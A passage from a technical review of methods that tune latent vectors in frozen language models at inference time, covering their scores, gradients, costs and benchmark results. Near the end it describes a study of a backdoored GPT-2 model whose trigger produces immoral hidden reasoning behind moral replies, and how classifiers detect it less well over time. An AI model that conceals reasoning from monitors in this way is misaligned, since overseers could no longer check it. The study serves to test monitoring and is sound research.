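As printed, both formulas rank the uniform distribution, which is as uncertain as possible, above the one with 0.99 on a single token. LTPO's score rises whenever the average log-probability of the top ten tokens falls. This happens when one token takes nearly all the probability and leaves the other nine almost none, which is the intended case, but also when the probability spreads to thousands of tokens outside the top ten. The score is lowest, at 2.30, when the probability is split evenly among exactly ten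 tokens, and either concentrating it or spreading it further raises the score. DMLR's formula fails for a related reason. It counts uncertainty only among the top ten tokens, so the measured uncertainty is small when those tokens together hold hardly any probability.

This can go wrong even when the distribution isn't completely uniform. Probability spread evenly over slightly more than 500 tokens scores above 6.22 under LTPO's formula, and an even spread over about 950 scores above 0.93 under DMLR's.

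With $k = 1$, LTPO's formula reduces to $-\log p$ for the top token, so the score wrongly falls as confidence rises, from 0.69 when that token has a probability of 0.5 to 0.01 when it has 0.99. With $k$ equal to the whole vocabulary, the formula works as intended, because the uniform distribution gets the lowest possible score. Ye and colleagues tested values of $k$ from 5 to 100 on a set of arithmetic problems, and accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed between 88.6% and 89.1%. They take this as a sign of robustness, but one would also expect it if the exact score mattered little.

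The effect of this on real runs depends on how much probability lies outside the top ten tokens. In ordinary text the top ten usually hold most of the probability, and both formulas then tend to favour concentrated distributions. This might not be true at a position that holds a heavily perturbed vector, and LTPO's noise can be far larger than a word embedding. One result suggests that LTPO's score is informative in practice, since keeping the highest-scoring vectors gave better accuracy than keeping those from the last round.

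The released programs could also differ from the printed formulas. Rescaling the top ten probabilities would alone put the 0.99 distribution above the uniform one, as the table shows. The documentation for DMLR's code, reproduced in GitPedia's *DMLR* (2025), names a file for the reward but doesn't give its formula, so it doesn't show whether the program rescales the probabilities.

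## How the vectors are updated

A score ranks sets of vectors, but the program also needs a direction to move them in. Backpropagation gives the exact direction when the text is fixed. If the text changes between rounds, the program has to estimate the direction, and some methods estimate it even when they could calculate it exactly.

### The exact gradient

Let $S^{(\ell)}$ stand for the hidden states at every position after layer $\ell$. At the input, $S^{(0)}$ contains the embeddings of the question, the vectors $H$ and the embeddings of the answer. For a model with $L$ layers, the chain rule gives

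$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial H} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial S^{(L)}}\,\frac{\partial S^{(L)}}{\partial S^{(L-1)}} \cdots \frac{\partial S^{(1)}}{\partial S^{(0)}}\,\frac{\partial S^{(0)}}{\partial H}.$$

Backpropagation works through this product from left to right, starting at the output. There the model computes one number for each vocabulary entry $v$, called a logit $\ell_v$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The log-probability of an answer token $y_i$ changes with the logits as follows:

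$$\frac{\partial \log p(y_i)}{\partial \ell_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - p(v) & \text{if } v = y_i, \\ -p(v) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A token with a probability of 0.99 sends back a signal of only 0.01 through its own logit, while a token at 0.5 sends back 0.5. The update therefore comes mostly from the uncertain tokens. The remaining factors carry the signal down through the layers, and self-attention carries it from the answer's positions to the vectors' positions, the same route by which the vectors influenced the answer. The last factor keeps only the part of the signal that belongs to $H$.

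Because the weights are frozen, the backward pass doesn't compute gradients for them. It therefore takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, roughly half of what a backward pass takes in training. If the vectors enter at a middle layer, the backward pass stops at that layer.

The simplest complete procedure alternates between writing an answer and climbing:

```
H ← starting vectors
y ← generate(x, H)
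repeat for each round:
    hold the text y fixed
    repeat for each step:
        J ← average log-probability of y, given x and H
        g ← gradient of J with respect to H
        H ← H + η g
    y ← generate(x, H)
return y
```

Scoring a fixed text is much faster than generating it. Because every token is already available, the model can compute all the log-probabilities in one forward pass, whereas generation needs a separate pass for each token.

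### Why the gradient stops at the text

The gradient in this loop shows how to make the current text more probable, but not which other text would be better.

Choosing discrete tokens prevents derivatives from passing from the next round's text back to the vectors that produced it. Under greedy decoding, a tiny change in the vectors usually leaves the most probable token the same, so the derivative of the choice is zero. At the point where another token becomes more probable, the choice jumps and has no derivative. Sampling doesn't help, because a sampled token is still a single discrete vocabulary entry. The text changes only if an update happens to push one token's probability past another's.

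### Different meanings of "raise your own log-probability"

A two-token example shows how much the treatment of the text matters. Suppose the model outputs a single token, either A or B, and one logit $a$ sets the probability of A to $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. With $a = 0.405$, $p$ is 0.6.

| What the program raises | Gradient with respect to $a$ |
|---|---|
| The log-probability of A, the likelier token, held fixed | $1 - p = 0.4$ |
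| The log-probability of a sampled token, held fixed, averaged over samples | $0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times (-0.6) = 0$ |
| The expected log-probability, $p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$ | $p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.24 \times 0.405 = 0.097$ |

Holding A fixed only strengthens the choice that greedy decoding would make anyway.

When the program samples tokens, drawing A raises the logit and drawing B lowers it. These effects cancel exactly on average, though each draw still moves the logit. If the program drew one token and kept updating the vectors until that token was almost certain, it would end up with A 60% of the time, the same odds as before tuning.

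Raising the expected log-probability is the same as minimising entropy, as the previous section explained. Here, the update raises the probability of whichever token is already more probable, and it is zero at $p = 0.5$, where the two tokens are equally probable.

A real model can produce far too many texts to add up in this way, so programs estimate the gradient from samples. For any reward $R(y)$,

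$$\nabla \sum_y p(y)R(y) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. It needs the derivative of the log-probability but not of the reward or of the token choice, which gets around the obstacle above. With $R = \log p$, the example gives $0.6 \times (-0.511) \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times (-0.916) \times (-0.6) = 0.097$, matching the direct calculation. (That reward itself depends on $a$, which adds one more term, but the term is the average that came to zero.)

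### LTPO's random trials

Ye and colleagues apply the same formula to random vectors instead of random texts. LTPO adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every number in $H$. The goal is to raise the average score $\mathbb{E}[R(H+\epsilon)]$.

The shifted vectors $A = H + \epsilon$ have a log-density of $-\lVert A - H\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to $H$ is $(A-H)/\sigma^2 = \epsilon/\sigma^2$. Putting this into the policy gradient, and using one random trial in place of the average, gives the update

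$$H \leftarrow H + \eta\, R(H+\epsilon)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2}.$$

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If $g$ is the true gradient and the score is roughly linear near $H$, then

$$R(H+\epsilon)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2} \approx R(H)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2} + (g\cdot\epsilon)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2}.$$

The term containing $R(H)$ has no information about the gradient. It averages to zero over many trials, but on a single trial it can be much larger than the rest. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward, from the reward, but LTPO does not use one.

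Suppose the current score is 5, one random shift raises it to 5.1, and the opposite shift lowers it to 4.9. With a baseline of 5, the program would move 0.1 units along the good shift or 0.1 units away from the bad one. Without a baseline, it moves 5.1 units along the good shift or 4.9 units along the bad one. Because LTPO's score is always positive, every update moves along the random shift, even when that shift lowered the score, and the score affects only the length of the step.

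Even with a perfect baseline, the gradient estimate would be very noisy. For eight vectors in the Llama model with 8 billion weights, $H$ has 32,768 numbers. Under the linear approximation, it would take about that many trials to reduce the error in the averaged estimate to the size of the gradient itself, and LTPO uses between 5 and 20 trials. Many of the random movements may be in directions that hardly affect the model, where they would neither help nor hurt.

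With Ye and colleagues' default settings and a score of 5, the first update moves the vectors one thousandth of the way to the shifted position that the model scored. The noise then shrinks by a tenth at each step. Because the formula divides by $\sigma^2$, the updates get longer as the noise shrinks, and the twentieth is about seven times as long as the first.

At the end, LTPO keeps the vectors from the step with the highest reward. It computes that reward on the shifted vectors, but the published equations don't specify whether it keeps those or the unshifted ones. If it keeps the shifted vectors, LTPO works largely as a random search that takes the best of about 20 draws. If it keeps the unshifted vectors, it answers with vectors that the model never scored.

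### Whether LTPO needs random trials

Ye and colleagues justify the random trials by describing the reward as "non-differentiable with respect to the input latent vectors". This isn't right for the formula they give. The reward averages the log-probabilities of the top $k$ tokens, and those log-probabilities are smooth functions of the logits, which vary smoothly with the vectors. Only the membership of the top $k$ can change abruptly. It does so when two tokens have equal probability, so swapping them leaves the score unchanged and produces a kink, not a jump. Everywhere else the derivative exists. For the score $C$ at one position,

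$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \ell_v} = \begin{cases} p(v) - \frac{1}{k} & \text{if } v \text{ is in the top } k, \\ p(v) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The derivative is positive for every token outside the top $k$, so gradient ascent on this score raises all their logits. This flaw in the printed formula lets a spread-out distribution score well.

Backpropagation could therefore compute the exact gradient of LTPO's score with one forward and one backward pass. LTPO uses random trials by choice, and their main advantage is that they need less memory. A forward pass alone can discard most of a layer's results once the next layer has used them, but backpropagation has to keep them for the backward pass.

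Using random trials instead of backpropagation saves LTPO only a modest amount of memory, because the model processes only the question and a few vectors during tuning. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, storing one hidden state per layer at two bytes a number takes about 0.26 megabytes per token, or 52 megabytes for a 200-token question. Even if backpropagation had to store twenty times as much, it would need about 1 gigabyte, compared with 16 for the weights. Random trials also work with software that runs models but can't compute gradients.

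### Weighting by a reward for the whole answer

LatentSeek and GradCuit both apply the policy gradient to text, using the model's evaluation of its own answer as the reward $R$. They differ in how far they backpropagate the gradient.

In LatentSeek, each vector $z_t$ meets only the output step, so the derivative has a simple form. If $w_v$ is the row of the output matrix for token $v$, the update for the chosen token $x_t$ is

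$$z_t \leftarrow z_t + \eta\, R\,\Big(w_{x_t} - \sum_v p(v \mid z_t)\,w_v\Big).$$

With a negative reward, the update moves the vector away from the current token and towards the average of the alternatives. The rest of the answer affects the update only through the single number $R$. Li and colleagues keep rewards at or below zero because a positive reward would reinforce the tokens greedy decoding had already chosen.

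GradCuit differentiates the log-probability of every answer token with respect to the inserted vectors $Z$:

$$Z \leftarrow Z + \eta\, R \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_Z \log p(y_i \mid x, Z, y_{<i}).$$

Yu and colleagues hold the written answer fixed, run it through the model in one pass and backpropagate through the upper layers. They update the vectors once before generating a new answer. In the two-token example, rejecting A gives a gradient of −0.4, and A's logit falls until it is below B's.

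The policy gradient strictly requires sampled text, but both methods use greedy text. Li and colleagues also tried sampling, and greedy decoding was more accurate in all ten of their comparisons on MATH-500. They suggest that relying on one sample instead of an average adds too much error.

Both methods also use Adam, an optimiser that divides each number's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. On the first step, little more than the gradient's sign remains, so rewards of −0.2 and −1 lead to almost the same movement. LatentSeek averages about one update per question on GSM8K and MATH-500, so the reward may mainly determine when the program stops.

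Li and colleagues conclude that the reward's guidance is essential, because average accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.2% to 63.0% when they gave every answer a reward of −1. But under their algorithm a constant −1 never reaches the stopping threshold, so the search would also keep altering answers that were already correct, which could explain some of the drop.

GradCuit's random-direction control has a similar complication. It replaces the gradient with a random direction and gives the whole step a length of 0.001. An ordinary first step changes each number by about 0.001, so across a dozen vectors of 4,096 numbers, the whole step has a length of about 0.2. The control moves the vectors about 1/200 as far, so it differs from an ordinary step in distance as well as direction.

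### Memory and passes

| Method | To compute one update | Layers in the backward pass | Text written during tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | One forward and one backward pass over question and answer | All | One answer per round |
| LTPO | One forward pass over the question | None | None |
| LatentSeek | A derivative at the output step | None | One answer and its grading per update |
| GradCuit | One forward and one backward pass over question and answer | Upper half | One answer and a verdict per update |

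Methods that write text spend most of their time generating it. A 300-token answer requires about 300 sequential passes, and the model then has to grade it. LatentSeek grades with up to four separate prompts, which cover the result, the calculations, the interpretation of the problem and completeness.

Memory matters most for the plain loop and GradCuit, because both backpropagate over the finished answer. With 2,000 tokens, storing one hidden state per layer for each token takes about half a gigabyte in the same Llama model, and backpropagation stores several times that. GradCuit needs about half as much memory as the plain loop because its backward pass stops at the middle layer.

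### A gradient through the token choice

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *∇-Reasoner*, deal with the blocked gradient by using an approximation for the choice of token. Their method keeps the weights frozen but doesn't insert latent thought vectors. It tunes the logits of the answer itself, with one number for every vocabulary entry at every position. The objective combines the total log-probability of the answer with the score $r$ from a separate reward model:

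$$\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\, r(y \mid x).$$

The log-probability is there to keep the text natural, since maximising the reward alone could produce text that scores well without being right.

For each token, the method works as follows:

1. The model writes a complete answer, and the program stores its logits.
2. The program adjusts the logits by backpropagation for up to 20 steps. In the forward pass, each position uses its single most probable token. In the backward pass, the program pretends that the position held the full set of softmax probabilities, which do have a derivative. This substitution is called a straight-through estimator.
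3. The program draws a new first token from the adjusted logits. If it differs from the old one, the model writes a new continuation.
4. The new token stays only if the reward model prefers the new answer. The program then moves on to the next position.

The gradient at each position reflects how well the token fits the text before it, how it changes the probability of the text after it, and how it affects the reward. Wang and colleagues note that earlier gradient-based methods for controlling text often left out the effect on later tokens.

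In one example, a buyer pays $80,000 for a house and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The model wrote that the house was now worth 80,000 × 1.5. Tuning changed the multiplication sign to a plus, and a later round changed the value from 120,000 to 200,000. The final answer was a profit of $70,000, which is correct.

Tuning the vectors for every token would often take hours per question, so the program skips positions where the model is already confident or the gradient is small. This removes 89% of the tuning steps. The program also reuses gradients until a token changes, and continuations from one position to the next.

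| Accuracy (%) | Greedy | Majority of 8 | Best of 8 | ∇-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 43.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 71.2 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 40.6 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AMC | 43.0 | 55.5 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 20.0 |

Best-of-8 sampling generates eight answers and picks the one with the highest reward, without using gradients. It accounts for most of the improvement over greedy decoding, and ∇-Reasoner adds about 1 to 4 points. On AIME 2025, majority voting did better than either.

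The reward model's rejection rates are more direct evidence that the gradients help. It rejected about 66% of new proposals with ordinary sampling and between 29% and 40% with tuned logits. Some of this difference could come from the number of attempts, because ∇-Reasoner can stop before eight, and the expected rejection rate for ordinary sampling is 66% over eight attempts but only 39% over three.

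Wang and colleagues report that ∇-Reasoner makes up to 40% fewer model calls than the sampling methods, but they count a pass over a whole sequence as one call, the same as generating one token. In their timing test on 83 AMC problems, ∇-Reasoner performed about 26 times as much arithmetic as best of 8 but took only slightly longer (152 seconds against 136), because the hardware can process a known text in parallel.

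They also prove that, in an idealised continuous setting, following this gradient indefinitely with added noise gives the same distribution of answers as using reinforcement learning to train the model on the reward, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. The actual method adds no noise and stops after 20 steps. Its results also depend on an outside reward model, so they don't show what raising the frozen model's own log-probability would achieve alone.

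### Inference-Time Rethinking

Like the plain loop, Inference-Time Rethinking alternates between writing a solution and making it more probable, with no external reward. It relies on a decoder that Kong and colleagues trained specifically to use the vectors.

The program doesn't tune the decoder's vectors directly. It tunes 64 noise vectors $z_0$, which a trained encoder $U$ converts into the thought vectors that every layer of the decoder attends to. More precisely, it tunes the mean and variance of a normal distribution $q$ over $z_0$ to maximise

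$$\mathbb{E}_{z_0 \sim q}\big[\log p(x, y \mid U(z_0))\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the current solution. The second term measures how far $q$ has moved from the standard normal distribution used in training, and it penalises vectors unlike those the encoder has learned to handle.

Like LTPO, this method draws random vectors around a mean. It writes each draw as the mean plus scaled noise, so it can backpropagate through the decoder and encoder to the mean and variance. Each draw therefore gives a derivative for every component of the mean and variance, whereas LTPO gets one overall score per draw. Thirty rounds of 16 steps require 480 backward passes, which is practical for a model with 0.2 billion weights.

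The solutions are sampled, so the two-token example suggests that the pull towards the model's own text should largely cancel at the first step of each round. The gain from repeated rounds may therefore come from other parts of the procedure. The objective also includes the question, which stays the same in every round, each solution gets 16 steps, and the program selects the most probable of 30 solutions at the end.

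Kong and colleagues offer a proof that the rounds steadily improve a bound on the log-probability of the question, but it assumes that neither writing nor tuning ever lowers the bound. Writing would meet that assumption if it used the model's whole distribution over solutions, but the program draws only one solution, and an unlucky draw can lower the bound.

They also report that their model beats others 10 to 15 times its size, including a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights that reached 22.7% on GSM8K. All the models in that comparison learned from scratch on about 385,000 worked arithmetic problems, without the usual pretraining, so the larger ones were far weaker than their standard versions. The small model scored 25.9% with a single round, so its architecture and training account for about 3 points of its final lead over Qwen2.5. The other 29 rounds raised its accuracy to 31.5%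 and account for nearly 6 points.

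## How tuned vectors differ from chain-of-thought text

Chain-of-thought text and tuned vectors both give a frozen model extra input before it answers. A problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, illustrates how each works. A merchant can buy either jewellery worth $5,000, which should rise in value by 2.5% within the month, or electronic gadgets worth $8,000, which should rise by 1.2%. The task is to find the largest profit the merchant can make. The jewellery would earn $125 and the gadgets $96, so the answer is $125.

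### One problem, two procedures

With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model writes its steps one token at a time. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the model calculated what each purchase would be worth at the end of the month. It chose the gadgets because $8,096 is more than $5,125, and gave the profit as $96. This answer is wrong, but ordinary chain-of-thought prompting stops there.

In GradCuit, this text is only the first attempt. The same model, acting as verifier, receives the question and the answer $96 and returns a negative verdict. The program then uses backpropagation to shift the vectors slightly so that the rejected text becomes less probable, and the model writes a new solution. The final version calculates both profits, compares them and reaches $125 in ten numbered steps. Yu and colleagues chose this successful example, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

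Unlike chain-of-thought prompting, LTPO generates no text while it tunes its vectors. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, it places ten vectors after the question. It runs the model 20 times with random noise added to the vectors, using a policy gradient to raise the model's confidence score. Intermediate results, such as dollar amounts in a word problem, can appear only once the model writes its reply.

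| | Chain-of-thought text | Tuned vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One token from a fixed vocabulary at each position | Any list of numbers of the right length |
| Where it comes from | The model's own next-token distribution | A search for vectors that improve a score |
| Order of processing | One after another | Side by side |
| Readable | Yes | No |
| Cost | One pass through the model per token | One or more passes per update, and in some methods a new answer each time |

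In both methods, the model still writes out its reasoning after tuning, but the vectors change where that text starts. LTPO even raised accuracy somewhat when the model could write up to 64,000 tokens.

Yu and colleagues also measured which parts of the text are most sensitive to the vectors. Using a Llama model with 3 billion weights, they computed the size of each written token's gradient with respect to the vectors. On all three benchmarks, the gradients were largest at connecting words such as "because", "therefore" and "however". They conclude that the vectors mainly influence how the model moves from one step to the next. Part of this pattern may have a simpler explanation, since tokens the model is unsure of produce larger gradients and there are usually several reasonable ways to begin the next step.

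### How much a vector can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, since $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$. Most carry much less because the model can partly predict them. A token with a probability of 0.44 carries 1.2 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes 65,536 bits, which is the maximum for about 3,900 tokens.

Information stored in a vector is useful only if it affects the model's reply. If two vectors always lead to the same reply, the difference between them is useless. A frozen model was not trained on most of the possible vectors of 4,096 numbers.

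The tuning method also limits how much information about the question a vector can hold. LTPO starts from the same placeholder embeddings every time and moves them in directions set by random noise. The question affects the vectors only through 20 scores. Ten vectors contain 40,960 numbers, but apart from the noise, those scores determine all of them. When Ye and colleagues varied the number of vectors from 1 to 16 on arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that storage did not limit it. Backpropagation can store more information about the question because it computes a separate derivative for every number.

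A common hope is that one vector could hold several lines of reasoning at once. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, explains that a continuous thought could in principle keep several possible next steps open, whereas writing a token forces the model to commit to one word.

Wu and colleagues' experiments on soft tokens count against this, because the model's output depended mainly on the highest-weighted word in each mixture. In tests of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, average accuracy was 2.3 to 6.4 percentage points lower with soft tokens than with ordinary sampled text. Text formed from the most probable word at each step was closer to greedy decoding than sampled reasoning was, so the mixtures had mostly removed the randomness of sampling.

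Wu and colleagues then randomly perturbed the weights in each mixture, so that the most probable word did not always have the largest weight. Accuracy rose to between 0.4 and 1.1 points above sampled text. They had tried seven settings for the randomness before choosing one, so part of this small advantage may come from that choice.

This result is relevant to tuned vectors because the three models weren't trained to use soft tokens. However, a tuned vector doesn't have to be a mixture of words, and the experiment didn't test how a model handles a vector that isn't one.

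### Working in sequence

The 8-billion-parameter Llama runs 32 layers in sequence to produce each token, then feeds that token back into the first layer to produce the next. After 100 tokens of reasoning, the next token can depend on a chain of more than 3,200 layers. In the merchant problem, the model can work out $125, write it down, and later use all 32 layers to compare it with $96.

Inserted vectors don't lengthen this chain, because the model processes them in parallel in a single pass. The first token of the reply still depends on at most 32 layers in sequence, whether there is one vector or sixteen. The extra positions let the model compute more at once. One position could in principle compute the profit on the jewellery while another computes the profit on the gadgets, but the comparison needs both results, so it has to fit into the remaining layers.

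Coconut's continuous thoughts add sequential steps, because each one requires a full pass through the model that depends on the earlier thoughts. According to *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, the same is true of CODI, which trains a model to compress written reasoning into vectors.

The tuning loop also runs in sequence, since each round starts with the vectors left by the previous one, but it runs outside the model. Each update moves the vectors in a direction expected to improve the score, whereas writing "5,000 × 0.025 = 125" completes a step that the rest of the solution needs. A long enough search might still find vectors that encode a result the model couldn't compute in one pass. However, GradCuit averages only 1.4 updates per problem across its main tests, which leaves little room for such a search. Most of the step-by-step work therefore still happens in the written text.

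### What each procedure costs

LTPO's 20 tuning passes each cover a short, fixed input, so together they take about as long as writing a sentence or two, whereas LatentSeek has to write and grade whole answers. Ye and colleagues timed both against chain-of-thought with the 8-billion-weight Llama:

| Average seconds per problem | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 5.8 | 62.6 | 55.6 |
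| LTPO | 5.7 | 31.8 | 24.9 |
| LatentSeek, two prompts | 49–62 | 872–1,002 | 512–708 |

LTPO took about half as long as chain-of-thought on the competition problems, even though it also writes out its reasoning after tuning the vectors, so its replies must have been shorter. The tuning may not be the reason, because LTPO also uses a different prompt from chain-of-thought, and the timings don't include the control with untuned placeholders.

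GradCuit's computing needs are closer to LatentSeek's. Yu and colleagues report an average of 2.42 written answers per problem, including the first, compared with one for chain-of-thought. That count excludes the text the model writes as verifier.

### Whether continuous thoughts affect the answer

If a model hardly uses the continuous vectors in its input, tuning them can have little effect. Three studies tested this in models trained to generate their own continuous thoughts. None tuned vectors for an ordinary frozen model, so their results apply only partly here.

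Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained four models with 7 to 8 billion weights to reason with five Coconut thoughts. They then tested the models on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, giving each question the thoughts from a different question. For comparison, they made the same swap with written reasoning.

Swapping written reasoning lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 percentage points and changed 53% to 75% of the answers, while swapping continuous thoughts lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 points and changed 8% to 23%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous thoughts act mostly as placeholders and that the rest of the model does the reasoning.

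Two features of the design probably widened the gap. The models learned to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles, so those thoughts may have helped little on exam questions. Written reasoning often states an answer, which a model given another question's reasoning may copy. With swapped text, two of the four models scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, concluded the opposite, that continuous thoughts encode reasoning steps and that the early ones are critical to the answer. Some of their figures are modest, however. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of answers, and replacing them with another question's thoughts changed 2.5%, compared with 95% for written reasoning. Their stronger evidence is that a single gradient step on an early thought changed 24.1% of answers,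 more than removing all the thoughts did.

This gradient step is the closest of these tests to tuning because it uses backpropagation to raise a log-probability while the weights stay fixed. But it raises the log-probability of the correct answer, which isn't available for a new question. The main comparison also lacks a random step of the same size, so it doesn't show how many answers would have changed after any small change to the vectors. On mathematics benchmarks, Chang and colleagues' gradient edits raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

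Huang and Qi (*When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, 2026) tested whether changing a thought affects the words that follow. They trained two versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 7B on the same logic puzzles, one to reason in text and the other in five continuous thoughts. They then added a steering vector halfway through each model's layers to push its replies towards a particular sentiment, political stance or degree of truthfulness. They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities of words for and against the target at the first token of the reply.

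In Llama 3.1, the strongest push moved the hidden states by similar amounts, 13.4 standard deviations for continuous thoughts and 11.9 for text. But on the sentiment task, it shifted the balance of next-word probabilities by only 0.15 percentage points for continuous thoughts, compared with 5.20 for text. Across the three tasks, the shift for continuous thoughts was 1% to 5% of the shift for text. In Llama 2, this proportion varied more, from 5% to 57%.

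A simple classifier could still read the task information from the continuous thoughts, but that information had little influence on the text. Huang and Qi call this a gap in the transition from latent reasoning to language. They caution that the two versions of each model have different weights, so the form of reasoning may not be the only cause.

An ordinary frozen model hasn't learned a separate mode of latent reasoning, so this exact transition doesn't arise when a program tunes its vectors. The finding still suggests a risk for LTPO and DMLR, which score the model's confidence at the vectors' own positions, because a search could raise that score and barely change the reply. GradCuit is less exposed because it takes its gradient from the written answer, and a change to the vectors that doesn't affect the text contributes nothing to that gradient.

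### Losing the readable record

Written reasoning lets people check how a model reached its answer, although the text doesn't always reflect the computation behind it. Continuous thoughts leave no text to check. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) tested whether a classifier could detect harmful reasoning in them. The study trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights to reason about social situations in Coconut-style thoughts, and planted two trigger tokens. The first trigger was meant to start immoral reasoning without changing the reply, and 91.7% of replies remained moral. With both triggers, 87.6% were immoral.

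The classifier had to distinguish thoughts produced when only the first trigger was present from thoughts produced by ordinary prompts. Its accuracy was 89.4% on the first thought but only 58.3% on the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramjee interprets this as immoral planning that fades as the model prepares a harmless reply. But the prompts also differed by the trigger token, so the classifier may have been detecting traces of that token.

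Tuned vectors hide less than this, because the model still writes its reasoning afterwards. In the merchant problem, anyone can check the ten steps that lead to $125, but no one can tell from reading the vectors why the model compared profits this time instead of final values. A classifier like Ramjee's might not help, since it learns from thoughts that one model generates in a consistent way, and a search could produce vectors unlike any of them.

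## Results on text-only models

The published tests of LatentSeek, LTPO and GradCuit use open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights and mostly mathematics problems. Today's strongest models solve nearly all the problems in these benchmarks without tuning, so the results mainly show how much tuning helps small models. All three methods use a policy gradient, each to maximise a different score, and none of these scores is the average token log-probability of the model's own output.

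| | LatentSeek | LTPO | GradCuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | The model's grade for its own answer | A confidence score at the vectors' positions | The model's verdict on its own answer |
| Source of the gradient | Derivative at the output step | Random noise added to the vectors | Backpropagation through the upper layers |
| Models | Five, 1.5 to 14 billion weights | Four, 3 to 14 billion | Five, 3 to 14 billion |
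| Benchmarks | GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024 | GSM8K, MATH-500, ASDiv-Aug, AIME 2024 and 2025 | GPQA-Diamond, GSM8K, MATH-500 |
| Limit on answer length | 1,024 tokens on GSM8K and MATH-500 | 4,096 tokens | 2,048 tokens, or 4,096 for Qwen3-4B |

### LatentSeek

Li and colleagues ran every model with two prompts. In one, they asked for the final answer in a box, as is usual for mathematics benchmarks. In the other, they asked for the reasoning and the answer in JSON. They compared LatentSeek with self-consistency (a majority vote over three sampled answers) and with best-of-3, which picks the sampled answer that the model itself grades highest. Best-of-3 generated slightly more text per problem than LatentSeek.

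| Average accuracy over five models (%) | Chain-of-thought | Majority of 3 | Best of 3 | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, boxed | 73.4 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 61.6 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500, boxed | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| MATH-500, JSON | 45.8 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 51.0 |
| AIME 2024, boxed | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2024, JSON | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. When prompted for boxed answers, the five models together solved 15 of 150 problems using LatentSeek, 8 using best-of-3 and 6 using chain-of-thought. LatentSeek tied with the best other method in seven of the ten AIME combinations of model and prompt, although Li and colleagues write that it beat every other method in all 30 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt.

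Much of the gain on GSM8K seems to come from formatting. Without tuning, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 68.1% of the problems correctly when prompted for a boxed answer and 15.3% when prompted for JSON. The problems were the same, so most of the JSON failures probably had little to do with arithmetic. LatentSeek raised the JSON score to 44.2%, still about 24 points below the untuned boxed score.

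With the boxed prompt, Li and colleagues added a reward for correct formatting on three of the five models. Those three gained 28.4, 16.4 and 2.8 points on GSM8K, while the two without it gained 1.3 and 0.5. These two already scored about 90%, so they had less room to improve.

A better prompt can sometimes improve accuracy about as much as tuning latent vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, Li and colleagues cite another team's score of 83.4% from a chain-of-thought prompt with a few worked examples, while LatentSeek's best score was 83.7%. On MATH-500, the worked examples gave 42.5%, compared with 54.6% for LatentSeek.

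Allowing more samples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. With the JSON prompt on GSM8K, best-of-10 averaged 66.7% and LatentSeek 77.2%. Most of this difference comes from the smallest model, which scored 7.7% with best-of-10, about half its score with a single greedy answer. Without that model, the averages are 81.5% and 85.4%.

Li and colleagues also tried a stronger model, Qwen3-4B, on AIME 2024. With boxed answers it solved 19 problems using chain-of-thought, 19 using best-of-N and 22 using LatentSeek. With JSON answers it solved 12, 16 and 17.

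#### How much depends on the grading

The model's grades for its own answers agreed with the answer key 82.7% of the time on GSM8K. When Li and colleagues replaced these grades with scores from a separate model trained to score mathematics, LatentSeek's average with the JSON prompt fell from 77.2% to 64.8%, only 3 points above chain-of-thought.

They then replaced the grading with the answer key. Average accuracy rose from 80.2% to 90.2% on GSM8K, from 57.8% to 75.5% on MATH-500 and from 8.6% to 13.0% on AIME. These runs stop as soon as an attempt is correct, so the figures count problems that the model solved at least once in up to 11 attempts. Getting these scores requires knowing the answers in advance.

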